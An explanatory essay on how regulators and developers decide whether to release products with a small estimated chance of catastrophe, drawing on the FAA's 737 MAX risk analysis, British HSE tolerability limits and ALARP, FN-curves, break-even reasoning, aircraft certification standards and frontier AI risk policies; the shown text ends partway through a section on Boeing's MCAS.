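# How organizations decide whether to release a product when the estimated chance of catastrophe is below one percent

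## What does a catastrophe chance below one percent mean at a release decision?

Airliners, crewed rockets, nuclear reactors, medicines, safety-critical software and the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models could kill a great many people but almost certainly will not. A release decision is the choice to let people use, launch or deploy such a product, or to hold it back. A catastrophe here is the worst outcome that a field plans against, which ranges from one patient's death to harm to all of humanity. Nobody can show that its probability is zero, so decision-makers work with a small number, often well under one percent. To interpret that number, they need to know what it is a percentage of.

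The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) faced such a decision in December 2018. A Boeing 737 MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air had crashed in October, after a faulty sensor led MCAS, part of the aircraft's flight control software, to force the nose down. On 7 November the FAA issued an airworthiness directive, a binding order to airlines, which reminded pilots how to react, FlightGlobal reported. FAA engineers then estimated that leaving the software unchanged would lead to 15.4 more crashes and 2,921 deaths over the life of the fleet, according to The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA’s faulty 737 MAX risk assessment*. The FAA let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix, which the agency expected by July 2019. On 10 March 2019 a second MAX crashed, in Ethiopia, killing everyone on board. The FAA grounded the aircraft only after this second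 crash.

### One estimate, several units

Fifteen crashes does not sound like a chance below one percent. In other units it is far below. According to the US House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, the FAA assumed an eventual fleet of 4,800 aircraft and a lifetime of 30 years. If every aircraft flew for all 30 years, that would make 144,000 aircraft-years, and the same estimate would convert as follows (the last row assumes 3,000 flight-hours a year):

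| Unit | Risk from the uncorrected flaw |
|---|---|
| Whole fleet, 30 years | 15.4 crashes |
| Whole fleet, one year | 0.5 crashes, or a 40% chance of at least one |
| One aircraft, 30 years | 0.3% |
| One aircraft, one year | 1 in 9,400 |
| One aircraft, one flight-hour | 1 in 28 million |

The flaw would expose a passenger on a three-hour flight to a risk of about one in nine million, which most people would reasonably ignore. But the FAA is responsible for every flight, so it would have to expect the same flaw to cause a crash every two years.

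The decision in December 2018 concerned the few hundred aircraft then in service and the months until the fix, so none of those rows quite matches it. Boeing had delivered 387 aircraft by the time of the second crash, in Ethiopia. At the FAA's average rate, the chance of another crash in the 97 days between the analysis and the Ethiopian crash was about 1%, and the chance of one before July was between 2% and 3%. The FAA could therefore have summarized its own figures as "fifteen crashes" or "about one percent", depending on the period it chose.

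Fields usually express risk in different units. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) compares several of them. US aviation limits failures that would prevent safe flight and landing to one in a billion per flight-hour, whereas nuclear regulators count by the reactor-year. A year has 8,760 hours, so one in a billion per hour is about one in 114,000 per year of continuous operation, which is much less remote than "one in a billion" sounds. This converts only the unit of time, and the limits may still count different events. The aviation figure counts a type of failure, while a nuclear limit may count damaged reactors or deaths among people living nearby.

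The number of accident scenarios the estimate covers also matters. US rocket-launch rules used to set separate limits of 30 in a million each for debris, toxic release and blast. Regulators later replaced them with one limit of 100 in a million for all three together. Koessler and colleagues point out that this barely changed the overall allowance, although a reader who saw only the two numbers might think the rules had become three times looser.

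### How bad, and for whom

Likelihood is the chance that a harmful event happens in the stated unit. Severity is how much harm it does, in deaths, injuries, money or some other measure. Multiplying the two gives the expected harm, which is the average harm over many repetitions of the same gamble. A 0.5% chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people has an expected harm of five deaths.

The formula in the National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022), a review of the method that the FAA used on the MAX, has one more factor. It multiplies the expected number of times a fault occurs by the chance that an occurrence ends in an accident, and then by the severity. Because the formula is a plain product, an error in any factor passes straight through to the answer. For the MAX, the FAA assumed that only one pilot in 100 would fail to react properly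 when MCAS misfired. The House Transportation Committee thought this far too optimistic, since one of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator. Had the true figure been one in ten, the estimate would have been 154 crashes, and the 97-day risk close to 10%. (Whether anyone can estimate such small probabilities reliably is a large question of its own.)

Expected harm also hides differences that people care about. Five certain deaths, a 0.5% chance of 1,000 deaths and a one-in-a-million chance of five million deaths all have an expected harm of five deaths. Many regulators don't treat such risks as equivalent, and set one limit for the risk to an individual and another for accidents that kill many people at once. The word "catastrophe" can also refer to harms of very different sizes. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework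 from the company that develops the Claude models, reserves "catastrophic risk" for harms such as existential threats or the destabilization of global systems. A 0.5% chance of an event that killed everyone alive would have an expected harm of about 40 million deaths, while a 0.5% chance that a medicine kills the patient who takes it has an expected harm of one death in every 200 patients.

It also matters who would be hurt. The FAA's MAX analysis counted five dead bystanders, who gained nothing from the flight, for every 100 dead on board. The FAA's method also separates fleet risk, which adds up the harm across all aircraft, from individual risk, which is the danger to one person per flight-hour. The individual measure is meant to catch serious defects in very rare aircraft, which might look tolerable in the fleet total simply because few people fly in them. US nuclear rules assess individual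 risk within one mile of a plant and risk to the population within 50 miles. Koessler and colleagues doubt that any such boundary is possible for an AI model that people can use anywhere.

### What happens when the decision comes round again

Organizations that release one product usually release another. Suppose a developer releases twelve versions, each with an independent 0.5% chance of catastrophe. The chance that all twelve avoid catastrophe is 0.995^12, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.995^12, or about 5.8%. Adding the twelve chances gives 6%, which is a close approximation while the total is small. Over 139 such releases, at least one catastrophe is more likely than not.

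*Complacency on Nuclear Safety*, a 1986 opinion article in the Los Angeles Times, cited safety analyses that put the chance of a core meltdown somewhere among 100 US plants at about 45% over 20 years. Spread over 2,000 reactor-years, that is only about 0.03% per reactor per year. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, later advised "considerable caution" about relying on averages from its 1985 estimates of core-melt risk, so the 45% is more useful for showing how small risks add up than for judging how dangerous the plants were. The forecast implied a 55% chance of no meltdown over those 20 years, and no US reactor melted down.

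Independence between releases is a strong assumption and often a wrong one. Twelve versions of a product may share a design, a test procedure and a mistaken belief about why the safeguards work. In the extreme case, one hidden fact determines whether all twelve are safe or all twelve are disastrous, and the chance of any catastrophe stays at 0.5% however many releases follow. In a more realistic case, there is a 10% chance that the developer's safety reasoning is flawed and each release carries a 5% risk, and a 90% chance that the reasoning is sound and there is no risk. Each release still has an average risk of 0.5%, but the chance of at least one catastrophe over twelve releases is 4.6%, compared with 5.8% if the releases were independent. If the reasoning is flawed, that chance is 46%. Correlation therefore makes it less likely that any catastrophe happens, but more likely that one will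 be followed by others. Because the releases share the same safety reasoning, checking it once is worth more than polishing each release.

If the first catastrophe ends the series, the 5.8% does not change, because it already counts every path with at least one failure. But the organization loses the benefits of the rest of the series and the chance to learn from the failure. Aviation improves partly because investigators study each crash and engineers correct the fleet. When a failure would leave nobody able to correct anything, the estimate has to be right beforehand. A clean record then gives little reassurance, because every developer has one before its first failure.

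### Before safeguards, after safeguards, and compared with what

Inherent risk is the risk before anyone applies safeguards, and residual risk is what remains afterward. Anthropic's policy calls residual risk "leftover risk", and a draft of the FAA's *TARAM Handbook* defines it as the risk that remains once a corrective program is in place. Marginal risk is the risk a product adds to what the world would face without it.

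Inherent, residual and marginal risk can differ widely, as an invented example shows. Suppose an AI model without safeguards has a 2% chance, over a year, of helping someone carry out a mass-casualty attack, which is its inherent risk. If safeguards remove nine tenths of that risk, the residual risk is 0.2%. Suppose also that rival models already create a 1% chance of such an attack, and that most people who would misuse the new model would otherwise misuse a rival. The release might then raise the total chance from 1% to 1.05%, making its marginal risk 0.05 percentage points, or one fortieth of the inherent risk.

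Each of these terms is open to dispute. The line between inherent risk and safeguards depends on what counts as part of the product. The FAA's estimate of 15 crashes already accounted for the November directive, so it was in one sense a residual risk, although the agency's method calls it "uncorrected". Ali Bahrami, then the FAA's head of aviation safety, told the House committee's staff that "pilots are part of the system". On that view, pilots' reactions were part of the design rather than an emergency fix.

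A harder problem with marginal risk is choosing the baseline. Koessler and colleagues ask whether it should include AI systems already on the market, the company's own earlier models, or models that competitors have yet to release. If every developer assumes its rivals will be reckless, each can call its own contribution small, and the total risk rises even though no single decision looks bad. Koessler and colleagues also insist on measuring marginal risk in absolute amounts, since a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks.

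### Four ways to decide

Once an organization has stated the risk properly, it still needs a rule for deciding whether to accept it. Some fields set a fixed numerical limit and refuse whatever exceeds it. Drug regulators make a benefit-risk judgment about whether a product's expected benefits justify its expected harms, with no set limit on either. A third rule requires the operator to keep lowering the risk until the next improvement would cost grossly more than it is worth. This standard is known in British safety law as ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable". Under a fourth rule, an organization approves a product if it leaves people no worse off than the existing alternative, or only slightly worse.

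In practice, organizations combine these rules. For a member of the public near a British nuclear plant, regulators treat a yearly risk of death above one in 10,000 as unacceptable and one below one in a million as broadly acceptable. Between two such limits, regulators commonly apply the practicability rule. Risks can also be compared within a single product. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes a principle known as "globally at least equivalent", which lets one risk rise if others fall by at least as much.

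The effect of a limit also depends on what action it requires when exceeded. The FAA's guideline for a fleet was 0.02, and the MAX estimate was 770 times higher. Exceeding the guideline required the agency, at a minimum, to issue a directive, which it had already done. The FAA had no numerical threshold for grounding an aircraft. The National Academies' reviewers thought this was right and wanted the FAA's Administrator to keep making that decision.

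### Decisions that can be undone

Grounding an airliner costs a lot of money, but the regulator can lift the order next month, whereas the deaths in a crash are permanent. The main argument for waiting when the harm is irreversible and better information is on its way is that an organization can still release later, but may not be able to undo a release. When the harm is reversible, the reasoning often favors releasing. A company that risks a few hours of service outage can release the product, watch for problems and fix them, and it will probably learn more from a week of real use than from another month of tests.

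The release itself may also be reversible to some degree. Ziosi and colleagues list gradual release, restricted access and hosted access among the options for AI models, and note that developers can halt a deployment or recall a model if the risk proves unacceptable. A company can switch off a model that runs only on its own servers, but it cannot get back parameters it has published for anyone to download. Switching a model off helps only with harms that people notice early enough to act on.

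Regulators sometimes accept a risk for a limited time on this reasoning. The FAA's draft handbook gives a method for calculating how long a fleet may fly while engineers prepare a correction. For large airliners, the limit is the date at which expected deaths reach three. With the MAX figures and 387 aircraft in service, that limit would have been reached in about 140 days, well before a fix in July. This suggests that seven months was a long time to wait, but it does not show that the FAA broke a rule, because the handbook's result is a planning aid and urgent cases follow a faster timetable.

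In some fields, delaying a release also harms people. Patients may die while a good medicine awaits approval, and those deaths are as permanent as any the medicine causes, so waiting for more data is no longer the reversible choice.

### Who makes the decision

Ziosi and colleagues note that in civil aviation, the FAA sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents, and manufacturers have to meet it. NASA decides for itself. According to its *Artemis II Flight Readiness Polls Go to Proceed Toward April Launch* (2026), the agency completed its own review on 12 March 2026 and polled "go" for a crewed mission. John Honeycutt, who chaired the mission management team, gave no specific risk figure for the rocket and spacecraft, KRDO reported. At Anthropic, which also decides for itself, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have the final say on whether a risk assessment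 is adequate and on the deployment plans that follow from it. If a comparison with other developers plays a major role in the case for going ahead, the board and a separate trust must also approve the assessment.

A company that approves its own product collects the revenue, while much of the possible harm falls on outsiders. It also produces the risk estimate and has a strong incentive to judge it low enough. Koessler and colleagues conclude that regulators are the most legitimate bodies to decide how much risk is acceptable. A regulator can also bind all competitors at once, which no single company can do. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's early policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Anthropic dropped that unconditional promise in the 2026 version, arguing that if one careful developer paused, careless ones might set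 the pace. That argument is much weaker where a regulator holds every developer to the same rule.

Outside approval did not guarantee that the MAX was safe. Boeing had not told the FAA about the test pilot's slow reaction, so the regulator was judging the aircraft without some of the manufacturer's most relevant evidence. Bahrami told investigators that he was not familiar with the details of the risk analysis. Steve Dickson, who led the FAA by the time of the congressional hearing in December 2019, defended the decision not to ground the fleet at once. Aerospace America reported that the agency had believed its emergency directive was enough.

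## Where do limits on acceptable risk come from?

Somebody had to choose the FAA's fleet guideline and the British limits for nuclear plants, because measurement can't determine how much danger is worth accepting. That depends on what people get in return and who bears the danger. Regulators and researchers have looked for a defensible basis for such limits in past behavior, surveys, the dangers of ordinary life and what people will pay for safety.

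### Risks that people already accept

In 1969, Chauncey Starr, then dean of engineering at the University of California, Los Angeles, proposed in *Science* that accident records show what risks people accept, an approach known as the "revealed preference" method. He assumed that society had reached a roughly optimal balance between the risks and benefits of each activity through trial and error, so a regulator could hold a new technology to the same standard. Starr compared deaths with benefits for mining, motoring, flying and electric power, among others. He concluded that acceptable risk rises with roughly the cube of the benefit, so twice the benefit justifies about eight times the risk, and that people accept about 1,000 times more risk from voluntary activities, such as skiing, than from involuntary ones.

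These figures depended heavily on how Starr handled the data. Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, fitted curves to the same points and found that risk rose with the 1.8 power of benefit for voluntary activities and about the sixth power for involuntary ones. The two refitted curves cross, so no fixed ratio such as 1,000 separates them. Starr's involuntary curve had only four points, and one of them, natural hazards, had no measured benefit. Starr had valued electricity at about $1,000 a year per American by estimating how much national output would disappear without it. Otway and Cohen used the utility industry's output instead and got about $100. Under a cube law, that tenfold difference in benefit changes the acceptable risk by a factor of 1,000.

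Accident records are a common starting point for limits on acceptable risk, including aviation's limit of one in a billion. Their main weakness, which better data would not fix, is that they show what people put up with, often without knowing the danger or having an alternative. For example, workers who breathed asbestos dust before anyone warned them did not accept the risk in any useful sense.

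### Asking people

Another way to set a limit is to ask people what risks they would accept. In *How safe is safe enough?* (1978), Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues had 76 members of the League of Women Voters, a US civic organization, judge the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies and say how much risk would be acceptable. The participants thought most current risks were too high. Their judgments also showed little systematic relationship between existing risks and benefits, which is hard to reconcile with Starr's idea that society had already found the right balance between them.

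*The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*, by Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, reports that later surveys supported one of Starr's claims, that people will tolerate more risk from an activity they consider highly beneficial. But voluntariness was only one of several influences, along with familiarity, control, fairness and the potential for catastrophe. Experts' judgments of "risk" closely followed yearly deaths. Laypeople could estimate yearly deaths reasonably well if asked, but they meant something broader by "risk", including threats to future generations.

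These survey answers are hard to turn into a limit. People who want less risk from nearly everything have not said what they would give up to get it, and 76 members of a civic organization are not a cross-section of the public. The answers also depend on how the question is asked. When people compared hazards directly, they judged homicide similar to war and terrorism, even though its ratings on a list of risk characteristics were very different from theirs. Surveys can help explain why people will not accept the same limit for every hazard, but they are less useful for setting one.

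### A small fraction of background risk

A regulator can set a limit by comparing a new risk with the dangers people already face. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), does this in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). Averaged over a lifetime, a person's yearly risk of death is about 1 in 100. An extra risk of one in a million a year raises that by 0.01 percent, which HSE regards as extremely small. The US safety goals for nuclear reactors also limit risk to a fraction of the background level.

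However, the background risk gives a regulator no basis for choosing a particular fraction of it as the limit. People also did not consent to the background risk, and few would call cancer acceptable because it is common. The method also ignores benefits, so it would set the same limit for a vaccine and a firework.

A limit on acceptable risk can be too strict as well as too lax. The UK government's *Building our nuclear nation* (2026) criticizes a target of 0.02 millisieverts a year for the public's radiation dose from nuclear sites. The average dose from all sources is 2.6 millisieverts a year. Radiation protection specialists commonly assume that the risk of fatal cancer rises in proportion to the dose, by 5% per sievert. On that assumption, a year's exposure at the target level carries a risk of one in a million, compared with about 1 in 7,700 for a year at the average dose. The government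 argues that the target leads regulators to require expensive upgrades with no health benefit.

### What people will pay for safety

Cost-benefit analysis measures a risk and the cost of reducing it in the same unit, usually money. Suppose 100,000 people would each pay £10 to cut their risk of death by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay £1 million for a change that prevents one death on average. American regulators call this amount the value of a statistical life, and British ones call it the value of preventing a fatality. In 2001 Britain's Health and Safety Executive used about £1 million, a figure it took from road planning, and doubled it for deaths from cancer. The amount is not the price of any particular person's life or the compensation due to a bereaved family.

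As HSE points out, cost-benefit analysis sets no upper limit on the risk one person may have to bear. It also depends on wealth. Richer people can pay more for the same reduction in risk, so a regulator that took willingness to pay literally would protect rich districts better than poor ones. The value it places on preventing a death comes from small changes in risk and does not carry over to large ones, since someone who would not spend £10 on safety equipment would still refuse certain death for £1 million.

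### The British framework

HSE concluded that none of these principles worked well everywhere, and combined several of them. The framework began with Sir Frank Layfield, who led the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. He recommended in 1986 that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable risk, saying that "the opinion of the public should underlie the evaluation of risk". HSE published its framework in 1988 and later extended it to other industries. The limits are yearly risks of death for one person:

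| Region | Workers | Public | What HSE expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 | Above 1 in 10,000 | Reduce the risk or stop, whatever the benefits, with rare exceptions |
| Tolerable | Between the limits | Between the limits | Reduce the risk until it is as low as reasonably practicable |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in 1,000,000 | Below 1 in 1,000,000 | Usually no further action, unless a reasonably practicable measure exists |

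The upper limits allow more risk than they appear to. A worker who spent 40 years at a risk of 1 in 1,000 a year would have a 3.9% chance of dying from the job. HSE explains that the limits reflect international agreements and the activities that are hardest to control, and that most industries have much lower risks. In 1999/2000, the death rate in British construction was 1 in 21,438. HSE therefore says the limits "rarely bite" and calls them guidelines to interpret with common sense, so rescuers, for example, may exceed them briefly to save lives.

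Public concern can also matter more than a low death rate. In 1993 four young people died on a canoeing trip at Lyme Bay. The past death rate from such activities was low, but after a public consultation the government introduced licensing for companies that provide them.

### ALARP and gross disproportion

Most practical decisions fall in the middle region, where risks must be reduced to a level "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The test comes from a 1949 Court of Appeal case, *Edwards v. National Coal Board*. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* explains that the owner must weigh the risk against the money, time or trouble needed to avert it, and may refuse a safety measure only if these are in "gross disproportion" to the risk.

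British courts have never said how far the cost of a safety measure must exceed its benefits to be grossly disproportionate, and the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) has no formula for it. As a rule of thumb, its nuclear inspectors start by treating costs as justified up to three times the benefits for risks to workers, twice the benefits for low risks to the public and ten times for high risks to the public.

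In an invented example, a chemical plant has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an accident that would kill 20 residents. A £300,000 shut-off valve would cut that chance to 1 in 100,000. On average, the valve would prevent 20 × (0.0001 − 0.00001) = 0.0018 deaths a year, worth £1,800 at £1 million per death. Over 25 years, with later benefits discounted at the Health and Safety Executive's effective rate of 1.5% a year, the total comes to about £37,000, or about an eighth of what the valve costs.

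An ordinary cost-benefit test would reject a safety valve meant to prevent an accident that would kill 20 people and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each year. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) may still require the valve, because it expects owners to spend up to a multiple of the safety benefit, and that multiple rises with the risk to each person. If the same 20 people would die in any such accident, each faces a 1 in 10,000 risk a year, the most that HSE considers tolerable for the public. With a factor of ten, the owner has to fit the valve. If the victims could be any 20 of 50,000 townspeople, each person's risk is only 1 in 25 million a year. With a factor of two, the owner need spend no more than about £75,000, although HSE also expects the size of the accident to influence the factor.

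The result depends heavily on the accident probability. If the true probabilities with and without the valve were ten times higher than estimated, the valve would cost less than its benefit, and if they were ten times lower, it would cost 80 times its benefit. HSE therefore wants owners to test their assumptions, and does not let a calculation override established good practice. If comparable plants already fit the valve as good practice, this owner will struggle to avoid fitting one.

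Critics argue that the nuclear industry takes ALARP too far. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce (2025), which the government created to speed up approvals, reported that current interpretations encouraged "a culture of risk aversion". In March 2026 the UK government said it would define "grossly disproportionate" in law for the nuclear sector but keep the tolerability framework. World Nuclear News' *UK nuclear regulators set out plans to implement reforms* (2026) reports that by September the Office for Nuclear Regulation had revised its guidance on safety cases, the documents in which operators argue that a plant is safe enough. A legal definition would make the duty more predictable, but if it fixed a single multiplier for weighing cost against benefit, inspectors could no longer apply a higher one where the risk is greater.

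### Many deaths at once

Limits on individual risk can permit large accidents. Suppose an accident with a yearly probability of 1 in 5,000 would kill 50 random residents of a town of 50,000. Each resident's yearly risk is 1 in 5 million, which is broadly acceptable, yet the town has a 1% chance over 50 years of an accident that kills 50 people.

In 1967, F. R. Farmer of the UK Atomic Energy Authority proposed a way to set limits on the risk of reactor accidents. He plotted possible accidents on a graph, with the amount of radioactive iodine released on one axis and the expected frequency on the other, and drew a line that no accident should cross. Under this limit, a release ten times larger had to be about 30 times rarer.

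Frequency-number curves, or FN-curves, show how often accidents that kill *N* or more people happen, for each value of *N*. HSE's limit is that an accident killing 50 or more people at a major industrial site should have no more than a 1 in 5,000 chance of happening each year. HSE based this on the industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames, where ministers had judged the risk barely tolerable after improvements. Like Starr's method, this uses a risk that society once tolerated as a standard for others. HSE warns that the limit may not suit very different hazards, such as a burst dam.

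A regulator that limits accidents killing 50 people to a 1 in 5,000 chance a year must also decide how much rarer larger accidents have to be. If an accident with ten times the deaths must be ten times rarer, the limit for 500 deaths is 1 in 50,000 a year. On Farmer's steeper curve, it must be about 32 times rarer, so the limit is about 1 in 160,000. The choice depends on whether the regulator considers one accident that kills 1,000 people worse than 1,000 accidents that kill one person each.

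Some analysts measure the social harm of an accident that kills *N* people as *N* raised to a power *a*. If *a* is 1, each death counts the same however many people die at once. If *a* is 1.2, an accident that kills 1,000 people counts as much as 3,981 separate deaths. Suppose a regulator must choose between removing a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of that accident and preventing three single deaths every year. With *a* at 1.2, the weighted harm from the large accident is almost four a year, compared with three for the single deaths, so the regulator would remove the risk of the large accident, even though this would mean two more deaths a year on average.

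The argument for giving large accidents extra weight is that they can overwhelm hospitals, wipe out a community and cause political and economic turmoil. Slovic and colleagues separate these social effects from the suffering of victims and their families, which is much the same whether people die in one accident or in separate ones. But they doubt that any function of *N*, the number of deaths, can capture the social effects. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island reactor caused no immediate deaths and few if any expected cancers, yet it transformed the US nuclear industry. They attribute this to people treating an accident as information about future trouble. This weakens the case for a fixed exponent on *N*, since a small accident may alarm people more than a large one. However, I would not apply equal weighting to accidents that destroy a society's ability to recover, because the count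 should then include later losses too.

### The break-even probability

All these limits leave the benefit of the particular product either out of the calculation or in the background. A decision-maker who cares only about expected outcomes can include it directly. Let *B* be the benefit of release, *H* the harm of a catastrophe and *p* its probability, with *B* and *H* in the same unit. The expected value of release is *B* − *pH*, so release pays if

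*p* < *B*/*H*.

Suppose a product would save 200 lives, and a catastrophe would kill 100,000 people. The break-even probability is 200/100,000, or 0.2%. At a probability of 0.1% the expected toll is 100 deaths and release pays. At 0.5% it is 500 and release does not. (If a catastrophe would also wipe out the benefit, the exact condition is *p* < *B*/(*B* + *H*), which hardly differs when *H* is much larger than *B*.)

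A product can pass this test and still be worth delaying. Suppose another year of work would halve the 0.1% risk, but the delay would lead to 20 deaths. Waiting would prevent 50 expected deaths, so it is better than releasing now, even though releasing now is better than never releasing.

The rule also ignores who gets hurt. If the 200 people saved live in a city, and the product exposes a village of 1,000 to a 10% chance of destruction within a year, the expected toll is 100 deaths, so the rule favors release. Yet each villager bears 1,000 times the yearly risk that HSE would allow for the public, and gets no benefit from it. The city could offer compensation, but villagers who died could not receive it. A limit on each person's risk prevents this kind of trade. The villagers' consent could affect whether the risk is morally acceptable, which a larger *B* could not.

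The rule has a different problem when *H* has no clear upper bound. If the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people alive, the break-even probability for saving 200 lives falls to 1 in 40 million. Counting future generations might make *H* a million times larger, which lowers the break-even probability to 1 in 40 trillion, and no evidence could show that a risk is that low. As *H* grows without limit, *B*/*H* approaches zero, and the rule forbids anything with any chance of catastrophe. But holding the product back may also carry some chance of catastrophe, perhaps because the product would have helped prevent one. Both choices then have unlimited expected harm, and the rule cannot rank them. Proposals for numerical limits on AI have to deal with this problem.

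This can happen even if no single outcome is infinitely bad. If accidents that kill at least ten times as many people are only ten times rarer, every tenfold increase in size adds the same number of expected deaths, and the total keeps growing as long as larger accidents are possible. HSE says that society regards some consequences as "too extreme, however small the likelihood". Taken literally, that position has the same defect as an infinite *H*, because almost nothing has a likelihood of exactly zero. In practice, somebody has to decide which probabilities are small enough to disregard.

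### When negligible risks add up

The standard objection to disregarding small risks is that they add up. One activity that exposes each of 70 million people to a one-in-a-million yearly risk of death kills 70 people a year on average. A thousand such activities would expose each person to a yearly risk of about 1 in 1,000, ten times HSE's limit for the public, even though HSE would class each activity on its own as "broadly acceptable".

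HSE's main reply is that many of these activities also make people safer. Electricity kills a few people each year, at an individual risk of around one in a million, but it saves many more by powering lights, heating and life-support machines. HSE says that, together, many such activities have improved health and longevity. I find this convincing for electricity, but it doesn't justify an activity that adds risk without making anyone safer, or that makes one group safer by putting another at greater risk.

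A more practical reply is that inspectors who pursue one-in-a-million risks have less time for building sites. HSE also does not entirely ignore risks below the line, because owners must still take any reasonably practicable precaution. In its 2026 plan, the UK government asks an expert panel to clarify what regulators should expect for these risks. If the panel's clarification weakened the duty to take low-cost precautions, this reply would be much less convincing.

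A regulator can also limit the total risk instead of the risk from each part. Otherwise a company could split one dangerous operation into ten and keep each below the limit. Britain's Health and Safety Executive prevents this within a site by applying its limit for multiple deaths to everything one company controls there, but nobody adds up the risks that a person faces from every source.

Limits on individual risk work best when the deaths are separate. In a population of 70 million, a one-in-a-million yearly chance of an event that kills everyone gives each person the same risk as 70 unrelated deaths a year. A limit on individual risk would put both in the broadly acceptable region. Only a limit on deaths in a single event would distinguish them.

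## How does aircraft certification use a limit of one in a billion?

Aviation's limit of one in a billion per flight-hour applies to a single "failure condition", meaning one harmful effect of malfunctioning equipment, such as the loss of all pitch control. An airliner has many possible failure conditions, and the manufacturer must satisfy the FAA about each one before the agency certifies the design.

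### Where the figure comes from

British regulators arrived at the figure in the course of certifying Concorde. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the agency's current guidance for manufacturers, retraces their reasoning:

1. They put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight-hours.
2. They estimated that about 10% of those accidents came from the design of the aircraft's systems. All system failures together should therefore cause less than one accident per ten million hours.
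3. Adding up every hazard to check that total proved impractical. They assumed instead that an aircraft had no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions, and gave each an equal share.

In symbols, 10^-6 × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10^-9. The FAA adopted the approach in 1982 and has kept the number ever since.

All three inputs are round figures, and the figure of 100 catastrophic conditions is an assumption. If an aircraft had 1,000 such conditions, each exactly at the limit, its systems alone would cause one accident per million hours, the same rate as the British estimate for all causes combined. The FAA says that its probability values are not accident-rate goals. It keeps them because aircraft designed this way have had an acceptable safety record, an argument from past accidents much like Starr's.

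The FAA requires a catastrophic failure condition to be "extremely improbable", meaning so rare that nobody expects it to occur in the whole working life of all aircraft of that type. For a very large fleet, the numerical limit of one in a billion per flight hour is less strict than that definition. The FAA expected a 737 MAX fleet large enough to fly about 432 million hours in 30 years. Over those hours, one condition exactly at the limit would have a 35% chance of occurring at least once, and 100 such conditions would cause about 43 accidents.

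### Severity classes

A manufacturer starts with a functional hazard assessment. Its engineers go through what each system does, ask what would happen if that function failed or misbehaved, and put each failure condition into a class. The class determines how rare the condition has to be:

| Class | Typical effect | Required rarity | Limit per flight-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | None | None |
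| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | Probable | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possible injuries | Remote | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Crew too overloaded to rely on, or a few deaths or serious injuries | Extremely remote | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable | 1 in a billion |

The FAA treats these limits as orders of magnitude because data on component failures are rarely precise. For the two strictest limits, it may accept a result up to three times the limit.

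### What the number cannot do alone

Besides a small enough calculated probability of catastrophe, the FAA requires that no single failure be catastrophic, however unlikely that failure is. Engineers have to assume that any one part will fail on any flight, and design the aircraft to survive it. The only exceptions are failures that any experienced person would agree will not happen, and the FAA does not let manufacturers use probabilities to argue for an exception. A clean service record "can never be enough" either, according to the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (1988), the version of the guidance that applied to the 737 MAX.

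Backups provide much less protection if they can fail together. Suppose two control channels each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing during a one-hour flight. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing both is 1 in 10 billion, which is within the limit. But if one failure in 100 has a cause that disables both channels, such as a fire or a shared power supply, the chance rises to about 1 in 10 million, or 100 times the limit. The FAA therefore counts any set of failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent.

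Hidden failures can also make an average misleading. Suppose there is a one-in-a-million chance that a backup has failed undetected, and the main system fails once per 1,000 hours. Multiplying the two gives one in a billion, which meets the limit, but everyone on an aircraft with a dead backup faces a 1 in 1,000 risk every hour. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), a rule that took effect in September 2024, limits this risk for catastrophes that need only two failures. The manufacturer must first show that a more fault-tolerant design is impractical. Then the chance that the hidden failure is present may not exceed 1 in 1,000, and the hourly risk once it is present may not exceed about 1 in 100,000. The one-in-a-billion limit still applies to the combination, so a design that only just met both new limits would have a combined risk ten times too high. An industry and government working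 group had recommended consistent rules on hidden failures in 2010, and European regulators adopted them in 2020.

The FAA does not assign software a probability of failure. Software errors are design mistakes, present from the first flight, and the agency considers it infeasible to estimate how many remain. Nobody could test software for long enough to observe a failure rate of one in a billion hours, either. The agency instead asks for "development assurance", a process in which engineers write down every requirement, check that the requirements are complete and correct, and verify that the finished system meets them. The industry's software standard, DO-178, has five levels of rigor, from A for software whose failure could be catastrophic to E for software with no effect on safety. A more rigorous level makes errors less likely, but nobody can convert a level into a number of failures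 per hour.

Manufacturers also do not assign a probability to pilots' mistakes, because the FAA does not think anyone can usefully calculate how often crews will err. If the manufacturer can show that pilots will recognize a problem and can correct it without excessive workload, the analysis assumes that they will correct it. A judgment about pilots can therefore move a failure condition from one class to another and change its limit by a factor of 100 or more.

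### How Boeing classified MCAS

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tended to push the nose up when the wing met the air at a steep angle. Boeing added MCAS to counter this by moving the stabilizer, the horizontal surface at the tail, to bring the nose down. MCAS acted on a single sensor's reading. Pilots could reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later.

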